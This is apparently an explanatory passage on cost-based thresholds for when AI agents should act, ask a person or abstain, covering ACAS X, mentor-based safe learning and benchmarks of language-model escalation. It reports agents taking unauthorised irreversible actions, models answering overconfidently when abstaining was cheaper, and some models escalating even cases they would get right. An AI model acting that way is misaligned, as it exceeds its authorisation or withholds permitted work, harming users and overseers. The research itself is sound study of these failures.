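An AI agent working on a document or a program can often do something useful while it waits for help, and it may find the answer on its own. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that ask the same person for help. In their example, a manager has delegated several purchases, and each agent lacks a detail such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The detail may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

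In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing detail, or wait. It can also submit a question, keep working while the question is open, and withdraw it if a search succeeds. The person is available with a fixed probability in each period and can answer one question at a time. Each unfinished task has a cost per period, and searching, interrupting the person with a question, and getting the person's answer each have a separate cost. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimise total expected cost.

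An agent that has finished its other work needs two thresholds, both on the number of failed searches. One tells it when to ask, and the other tells it when to stop searching after it has asked. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search would then find it half the time, the chance that the next search succeeds falls as follows:

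| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next one succeeds | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

After asking, the agent should search again while the person is unavailable if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / chance that the person is available) > cost of a search.

Suppose an answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, the person is available half the time, and a search costs 0.1. The bracket then equals 3, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. The agent therefore stops searching after five failures.

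The threshold for asking also depends on the cost of the interruption, which the agent can still avoid if its search succeeds. The agent should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failure if it costs 3, after three failures if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

An agent can do better by asking sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, a single search would settle whether they do, and an interruption costs 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so the person answers half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately and do that work while the person answers, or search if the person is unavailable. Under this policy, the person answers 75% of the time, but the total cost is lower than if the agent had searched first. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number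 of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention.

The agents' ability to search also makes it harder to choose which question to answer first. Suppose three tasks each need only one missing detail to be finished. Task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its detail. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the expected cost is 6.10 if the person answers A first and 6.14 if the person answers B first. Adding task C, which is the least urgent and which only the person can resolve, raises these figures to 7.65 and 7.36, so it becomes better to answer B first. A's agent can search in the meantime, and it will probably succeed, which leaves the person free to answer C.

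So no score calculated from each task separately can always give the right order. Ranking by expected saving works for the five cars because none of them can resolve its own uncertainty while it waits. Scores that include a common penalty for using attention may still be good approximations.

Calculating the exact optimum becomes impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair. They then calculate the extra cost when a pair shares one person instead of having a person each. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time, and delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The policy adds the extra costs for all pairs to the costs of the separate tasks and chooses the action with the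 lowest estimated total. It is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information, and its cost is at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed.

They compared policies on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, where they could calculate the lowest possible cost:

| Policy | Average excess cost | Largest excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Each agent ignores the others | 1.24% | 21% |
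| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |

With so few tasks, most of the gain over the simple rules came from weighing each agent's own costs properly. Accounting for other agents' need for the shared person added little on average, but this benefit grew with the number of agents. With four tasks, the pairwise policy had a 2.3% lower cost than the policy that ignored other agents, and with 48 tasks its cost was 12.1% lower.

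In a further test, the language model gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person answering questions. It chose the right supplier in all 640 cases. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was costly, pairwise prices reduced costs by 11.2% on average compared with ignoring the other agents. Agents using pairwise prices made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per group. Agents that ignored the others made no searches and asked all four questions, because a search wasn't worth its cost to any single agent. There were only ten groups and the saving varied widely, but the average was close to the predicted 9.4%. When the person was always available and searching was costly, the two policies cost the same.

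The method depends on a good estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set that estimate 20 percentage points too low, the pairwise policy had an average excess cost of 0.74%, compared with 0.53% for the policy that ignored other agents. The model also assumes that answers are always correct, that an agent never acts on a guess, and that one agent's search results are independent of another's. A blackout breaks that last assumption, because whatever stops one car from resolving its uncertainty is likely to stop the others too.

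## Thresholds when decisions follow one another

An agent that checks for novelty at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% per step, a task takes 100 steps, and the steps are independent. The chance of finishing without a false alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so false alarms interrupt about 63% of tasks. At the least-cost threshold in the running example, the false-alarm rate is 8.9% per step, and only about one task in 11,000 would finish without a false alarm.

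A false-alarm rate of 8.9% can still be right despite this accumulation. If each alarm costs 1 and the agent then carries on, false alarms cost 8.9 per task on average, and the least-cost rule already accounts for the tradeoff between that cost and the cost of misses. Accumulation is a separate problem when a single alarm ends the task, because a false alarm then costs the value of everything left to do. An alarm ended the task for the simulated aircraft, which braked on the runway and could not resume.

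### A rate per step, per task or per hour

Scores at successive steps are rarely independent. If one camera frame from a delivery robot gets a high score, the next probably will too. The table is for the detector from the running example, assuming that scores for familiar inputs stay constant for a while and then change at random.

| Scores change | Tasks interrupted at 1% per step | Rate per step that interrupts 1% of tasks | Detection rate at that setting |
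|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 63% | 0.01% | 4% |
| Every 10 steps | 9.6% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Once per task | 1% | 1% | 37% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, every row averages one false alarm per task. Dependence concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks. In the last row, 99 of every 100 tasks have no false alarms and the remaining task has 100.

The detection rates are for a single score. If a novel state lasts ten steps and the scores are independent, the detector in the first row catches about 35% of such states by the tenth step. Some of those detections may come too late to stop the robot from driving through the glass.

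A designer who doesn't know how the scores at different steps depend on each other can divide the target false-alarm rate by the number of steps. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the rates for each step, so a rate of 0.01% per step always keeps a 100-step task within 1%. If the scores are strongly dependent, this makes the threshold much stricter than necessary, and the agent misses many problems it could have caught. Calibrating on the highest score from each task avoids this.

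A false-alarm rate per step is also hard to interpret unless the length of a step is known. At ten camera frames a second, 1% per frame is 360 false alarms an hour, and at one frame a second it is 36. A limit per hour doesn't need to change with the frame rate, and it can be compared directly with the number of requests operators can answer in an hour. A limit per task makes more sense when one alarm ends the task, but it would make detection weakest on long tasks, which encounter the most novel states. For example, keeping false alarms to 1% of 1,000-step tasks could require a rate of 0.001% per step, at which the detector catches only 1.2% of novel states.

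### Waiting for another look

The least-cost threshold compares acting now with falling back now. Often the agent can also wait and look again, and what it does now may change its options later. The Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who worked on such problems in the 1950s, takes both into account:

V(s) = min over actions a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The best action minimizes the sum of its immediate cost and the expected cost of acting optimally afterwards.

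Suppose the agent can act, fall back or wait, and that acting or falling back settles the matter. If p is its current probability of novelty and w is the cost of waiting, the equation becomes

V(p) = min { pM, c, w + E[V(p′)] },

where p′ is the probability after the next observation.

For example, let p be 0.4%, with M = 500 and c = 1 as before. Acting has an expected cost of 2 and falling back costs 1, so the one-step rule would have the robot fall back. Now suppose that it can pause at the kerb for a cost of 0.1 and take one more reading, which flags 90% of novel states and 10% of familiar ones. The calculation starts from the last decision:

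- The reading raises a flag 10.3% of the time. The probability of novelty is then 3.5%, and the robot should fall back at a cost of 1.
- Otherwise the probability drops to 0.045%, and the robot should act at an expected cost of 0.22.

The total for waiting is 0.1 + 0.103 × 1 + 0.897 × 0.22, or about 0.40, which is less than half the cost of falling back at once. Repeating the calculation for other values of p gives two thresholds instead of the single threshold of 0.2%. The robot should act when p is below 0.045%, fall back when it is above 1.6%, and look again in between.

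The second reading is valuable only if the robot can still respond to it. Suppose the robot can get the reading only by rolling into the junction, where stopping in response to a flag costs 10 instead of 1. The expected total cost is then 1.23 even if rolling forward itself adds no cost, so the robot should stop at the kerb. If the robot could not stop in the junction at all, the reading would have no value, and rolling forward would have the same expected cost as acting, which is 2.

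A one-step comparison can therefore make an agent too cautious or too bold. A robot can stop when it only needed to look again. If the comparison counts only the harm done during the current step, the robot can also enter a junction, because the danger comes in later steps. The simulated drone that waited for a route to safe ground before crossing a road avoided the second mistake.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

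Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which has to decide when to interrupt the pilots. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, issues an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Its engineers wrote by hand the rules it follows, which project each aircraft's path in a straight line. A newer system, ACAS X, looks up its decisions in a table computed with the Bellman equation.

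Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, set out the approach that led to ACAS X. They give each encounter a cost of 1 if the aircraft come too close and λ if the system issues an alert. In the terms used so far, λ is c/M. Their example sets λ at 0.1, an arbitrary choice that makes a near collision as bad as ten alerts. Because people may find it hard to choose this ratio directly, they suggest picking the λ that gives the required level of safety.

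Their simplified model covers the last 20 seconds before two aircraft pass. It keeps track of the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time left and any instruction already given. The aircraft speed up or slow down vertically at random, and the pilot takes five seconds to respond. A method called dynamic programming then fills in the table from the end:

1. At the moment of passing, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, and 0 otherwise.
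2. For each state one second earlier, the computer works out where each action is likely to lead and averages the costs of those states. It adds λ if the action is a first alert.
3. It records the cheapest action and its cost.
4. It moves back another second and repeats the calculation.

The table has 2.14 million states, and a desktop computer can fill it in within seconds.

Each value of λ gives a different table. Kochenderfer and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 encounters at each setting. The encounters were dangerous by design, and about 20% ended in a conflict when the penalty for alerts was so high that the system never issued any. With a very low penalty, about 1% did, but the system alerted far too often. The resulting curve of safety against alert rate is the equivalent of an ROC curve for a whole sequence of decisions. The 2010 report proves that no policy with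 the same alert rate has fewer conflicts than the one on this curve, if the model is right and the grid of states is fine enough.

### Why the best policy sometimes delays an alert

A small example from the same report shows how a threshold on current risk can fail. Without an alert, a conflict is certain. An alert at the next step would certainly prevent it, but an alert now might not. Suppose an alert now leaves a 20% chance of conflict, and λ is 0.1. The expected cost is then 0.3 for alerting now and 0.1 for alerting at the next step. A rule based only on the risk without an alert would still alert now, whatever its threshold, because that risk is 100%.

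An early alert can be worse than a later one because the system has to choose a direction. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, show this in a plot of the best action when both aircraft are flying level. With plenty of time left, the best policy alerts if the other aircraft is somewhat above or below, but waits if it is at nearly the same altitude. In a few seconds, random movements may show which aircraft will end up higher. Waiting avoids some alerts altogether, as well as instructions in the wrong direction that the system would later have to reverse. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay.

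The same plot has a second region without alerts, in the last five seconds. This region exists only because the simplified model assumes that the pilot always takes five seconds to respond, so an alert this late would add its own cost and prevent nothing. If some pilots may react at once, a late alert can still help, and the version of the model used to build ACAS X allows for a wide range of response times.

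A threshold rule can imitate the useful delay without calculating the value of waiting. One rule in the 2010 report waits as long as both climbing and descending would keep the risk below the threshold, and alerts once only one of them would. Kochenderfer and colleagues think such rules may come close to the best policy, but leave measuring how close to further experiments.

When sensor readings leave the aircraft's positions uncertain, ACAS X averages the table's costs over the possible positions. This shortcut amounts to assuming that the uncertainty will vanish by the next second. It does little harm here, because an instruction to climb hardly affects how well the sensors work. It would suit the robot at the kerb poorly, because the robot would value every pause as if the next reading were perfect and would keep taking readings until the chance of novelty was below 0.02% or above 90%.

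### How ACAS X compared with TCAS

In simulations reported in the 2012 article, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts, though the alert counts in the article's chart imply a reduction of about a third. Alerts fell by 56% in encounters where aircraft deliberately passed 500 feet apart vertically, and by 78% where the separation was 1,000 feet. A better policy can reduce both kinds of error at once because TCAS was not on the best possible trade-off curve.

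However, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. The engineers had left these approaches out of the model because they are risky only when somebody makes a mistake. Two aircraft descending side by side are following a plan, but aircraft in the model move at random, so the pair looks like a possible collision. The policy was optimal for the model, and the extra alerts came from the omission of this routine situation.

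ACAS X has since gone through two major flight tests, with 279 scripted encounters, and a nine-month trial in ordinary operations across the United States. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, now has published international standards and that the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued instructions for manufacturers. In October 2025, the rules still required TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X enters service. The costs in the table now include separate penalties for strengthening or reversing an instruction. Balancing safety against these operational goals took 15 months of repeated adjustment and testing.

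### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

ACAS X relies on a model built from months of radar data. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such model, and it cannot safely learn one by trial and error if some mistakes are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead.

At each of T steps, the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. Small risks accumulate, as false alarms do, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The goal is therefore to make the total risk small, not just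 the average risk per step. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's.

The main assumption is local generalisation. If x and x′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of survival by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

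This alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, if an agent asks its mentor for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor certainly would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks for the safe action in 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

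The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. This means that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies the agent knows, and that the class is simple enough for ordinary learning methods to work when mistakes are harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes a limited number of mistakes even if an opponent chooses the situations. A weaker condition, a finite VC dimension, is enough if randomness spreads the situations out so that an opponent can't pick them exactly.

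Under these assumptions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to choose a proposed action.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
3. It looks through its recorded answers for those in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the one given in the most similar situation.
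4. If even that situation is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The distance in step 3 is a novelty score, and step 4 applies a threshold to it. The first two steps make disagreements with the mentor rare, and the last two limit the damage from each. If L is 1 and the distance limit is 0.0001, 100 departures from the mentor's choice add at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

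As the planned run length T grows, the regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks both approach zero. Total risk is lower for a longer planned run because the designer sets a stricter distance limit at the start, but it doesn't shrink as a particular run goes on. The number of questions still rises, but more slowly than the number of steps. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

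### Earning a reward as well as surviving

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn a reward, since an agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In the paper's simplest example, one action leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other leads to "Hell", where it is low forever. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance, so an agent without a mentor or other information can't do better than guess.

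Under the 2025 definition, regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Some earlier work evaluated an agent only by how well it did from the states it had reached. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell acts optimally, since no action there is better than any other. The 2025 definition also counts the reward the agent loses at every step after it enters Hell.

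The proof uses the earlier result almost directly. One wrong step can lose the reward from all the steps that follow, so the agent's expected loss is at most T + 1 times the bound on its total added risk. If that bound is 1% for a run of 10,000 steps, and the reward for each step is at most 1, the loss is at most about 100. As runs get longer, the added risk approaches zero, so the average reward per step approaches the mentor's. The proof requires local generalisation to hold for how actions change the state, so that copying advice from a similar state leads to similar states.

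The rate of asking may fall very slowly. In the 2025 paper, the bound on it is proportional to

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a state. With one feature, a run has to be 16 times as long to halve the bound. With ten features, it has to be about four million times as long. For a run of a million steps and ten features, this factor alone is 53%, so the theorem would allow an agent that asks at every other step. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

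### What the guarantees leave out

Both papers assume that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has. At the Chicago bus shelter, clear glass may look almost the same as open air to a camera, so the distance between the two scenes is tiny while the difference in risk is large. Local generalisation therefore fails if the camera image is used to describe the scene. The papers require only that the agent can measure distances in some description that places the two scenes far apart, but a robot whose sensors have all missed the glass can't do that. Without local generalisation, catastrophe can be unavoidable even when the mentor's policy is simple and chance spreads out the situations.

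The mentor is also idealised, answering every question before the agent has to act and following one fixed policy throughout. An operator with a queue of waiting cars does not always answer in time, and one who approves more and more requests as the day goes on is not following a fixed policy.

Neither paper assigns a numerical penalty to asking a question. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of questions as separate goals, and note that it is unclear how to choose the trade-off between them. A designer who has penalties for questions and failures can't simply put them into the one-step rule, because the answer to one question may be useful in many decisions.

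In the example with 10,000 sections, suppose a question costs 1, each failure costs 5,000, and the agent carries on after a failure. Guessing has an expected cost of about 0.06 per step, so under the one-step rule the agent would never ask. But the agent will visit each section about 100 times, and one answer settles the safe action for all those visits, so asking on the first visit saves about 6 in expected failure costs. If only ten visits remained, the answer would save about 0.6, which is less than the question costs, and the agent should guess. An agent that can remember answers should therefore ask more readily at the start of a long deployment than near its end.

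## How well AI agents follow cost-based thresholds

So far, designers have set the thresholds and programs have applied them. A language model working as an agent often decides for itself when to ask a person, using a threshold that nobody wrote down. It may decide badly because it misjudges its chance of being right, because it ignores the costs in its instructions, or because those costs are wrong. Any of these faults can make it ask too often or too rarely, so the number of questions doesn't show which fault is responsible.

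### Measuring an implicit threshold

An agent's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it switches from asking to acting. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this threshold for eight language models. The models had to predict human decisions from four large datasets: whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case included information about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, such as a note that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

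The signals covered a range of accuracies. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The prompts mentioned no costs, so a model had no stated target to miss. But by Chow's rule the least-cost threshold is 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error), so each threshold implies a price for errors:

| Model | Switches to acting at | Implied cost of an error (asking = 1) |
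|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of all cases even if it were certain to be right. No positive cost of escalating can justify that. Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would raise the implied cost of an error fivefold, even with the same prompt.

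The single number is a rough summary. Overall, every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but several of the curves went up and down.

### How a biased estimate shifts the threshold

Agents seldom get such a clear signal of their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For example, if a model escalates 30% of cases without a signal, and also 30% when told its accuracy is 88%, its implied estimate is 88%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that a model treats its own estimate the same way as a stated one, which may not be true.

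A constant bias has a simple effect. Let p be the true chance of being right and p + μ the agent's estimate. With a threshold of τ, the agent acts when p + μ > τ, which is the same as

p > τ − μ.

With a threshold of 75%, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points will act when its true chance is only 65%. If asking costs 1, acting in the worst affected cases costs on average 0.4 more than asking when an error costs 4, and 2 more when an error costs 20. Underconfidence can be just as disruptive when errors are costly. If an error costs 20, the threshold is 95%, and an agent that underestimates its chance by 5 points would act only if its true chance of being right were 100%.

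Raising the threshold by μ cancels the bias in a model's self-estimates only if that bias is constant. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But across conditions, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments, so no single shift in the threshold could correct both.

A bias in an agent's confidence can also hide a badly placed threshold. Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 15 points and acts only when its estimate is above 90%. It then acts whenever its true chance is above 75%, which is the least-cost rule when an error costs four times as much as asking. Correcting only its confidence would make it also ask when its true chance is between 75% and 90%, where acting costs less. Mixtral 8x7B was an extreme case, with the highest self-estimate of the eight models and one of the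 two highest thresholds.

Even an unbiased confidence estimate may be useless for deciding which cases to ask about. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a system that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If an error costs 4 and asking costs 1, this system should ask every time, at an average cost of 1 per case. An agent that could tell which 40% of its answers were wrong would ask only about those, at an average cost of 0.4 per case.

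Long tasks make estimation harder. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, when an agent may already have taken actions it can't reverse.

### Telling a model what errors cost

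DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which sets the least-cost threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the least-cost rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
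| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The models in the first row weren't given the cost ratio, so their low scores don't show a failure to follow it. In the second row, the smaller Qwen model was given both the accuracy and the cost ratio, but its decisions barely improved until it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model's predictions became more accurate but it also escalated less. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their percentages are less precise.

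Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. Training covered three datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made 98% to 100% of its decisions correctly in every test, including those on the film dataset, which was not used in training.

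Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the exact figure matters, and the score fell to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught the model to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own accuracy.

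### Scores that contain a threshold

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30% sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found this grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

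If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to

p > t.

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which would actually make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure of 3. A penalty of 3 gives the same threshold as the 4:1 cost ratio above because an error in this scheme also loses the point a right answer would have earned.

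Kalai and colleagues also describe a version of the same incentive that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) creates the same incentive with scores of 1 − t, 0 and −t respectively, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − t on average. It adds that the incentive doesn't give a model knowledge of its own chance of success.

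Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised all four models' scores, for example from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

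*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that several frontier models almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties. Models may fail to abstain even when their confidence is reliable. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of the open model Gemma 3 27B closely tracked its error rate, but without an instructed threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%.

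A model may also abstain often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were abstaining because errors carried a high penalty.

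Moon then tested models without requiring them to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. These two could partly apply a threshold to a stated probability, but when they had to judge their own answers, the same change in threshold moved their abstention rates by only about three points.

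### Confidence thresholds for tool-using agents and robots

An agent with software tools can do more than answer or abstain. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried each permitted kind of action from each one: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The original agent then carried out the rest of the task. Each run gained points for success and lost points for interaction and for any irreversible action without the required authorisation.

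The researchers used these outcomes to train a small controller that chooses the next kind of action. They compared the controller with simpler rules, measuring each against the best policy of always taking the same kind of action.

| Rule | Gain per decision |
|---|---|
| Trained controller | +0.0092 |
| Stated confidence with a cost-based threshold | +0.0024 |
| Always search | −0.0073 |
| Stated confidence without costs | −0.0111 |
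| Random choice | −0.0629 |
| Always ask | −0.1648 |
| Always make an irreversible change | −0.2104 |

Accounting for costs made stated confidence more useful, but the gain of 0.0024 is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.0019. Always asking did much worse than choosing at random. Part of that loss depends on the penalty for asking, and a higher penalty for unauthorised actions might narrow the gap. However, asking gave little protection in these tests. Unauthorised irreversible actions occurred in 4.3% of the runs that began with a question, probably because the same agent carried on after the answer.

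The controller helped only when it intervened sparingly. When it ran throughout each task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the overall score by 0.071. When it handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row, it overrode 23% of decisions and raised the score by 0.034. Its training data recorded the effect of one override at a time, not of many in succession. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the average score rose for all three sizes of agent, although for two of them the gain could be due to the choice of tasks. Unauthorised irreversible actions became more common even as scores improved.

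The best threshold for a robot depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of an error divided by the cost of deferring. Gaus and colleagues calculated the best threshold for classifiers of human activity at cost ratios from 0.5 to 20. Their threshold is the highest uncertainty at which a prediction is accepted, so a lower value is more cautious. At low cost ratios the best value was 1.0, which accepts every prediction, and at a ratio of 20 it was 0.236, which defers often. A robot that kept its threshold at 1.0 after the cost ratio rose would never defer, however uncertain its predictions were.

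The threshold is useful only to the extent that the uncertainty scores rank errors correctly. On one dataset, acting on only the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. At that error rate, acting on the whole tenth is worthwhile only if an error is less than about five times as bad as deferring. The scores ranked errors reliably only once the classifier reached a minimum accuracy, which varied from about 33% to 70% between datasets. They were close to useless at recognising kinds of activity missing from the training data, so a robot in a novel state could not rely on this threshold to stop it.

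### Benchmarks for agents that should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop before they do damage, which question-and-answer tests can't show. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is safe to complete, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or conflicting records. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

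| | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 passed 52.5% of pairs. Newer models have since replaced all three as their companies' leading systems, but models that are better at completing tasks are not necessarily better at holding back. Successive Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

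The two top models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have almost the same score but suit different jobs. Suppose every failure to act is a needless halt that costs 1, every failure to hold back is a miss, and no other mistakes count. If half of all tasks call for restraint, Claude has the lower average cost whenever a miss costs more than about 1. In the running example, where one state in a thousand calls for restraint and a miss costs 500, Gemini's average cost is 0.27 per decision and Claude's is 0.34. Claude's would be lower only if a miss cost more than about 1,000. These figures are rough because some of the failures to hold back were harmless. In 17.8% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent stopped without explaining why.

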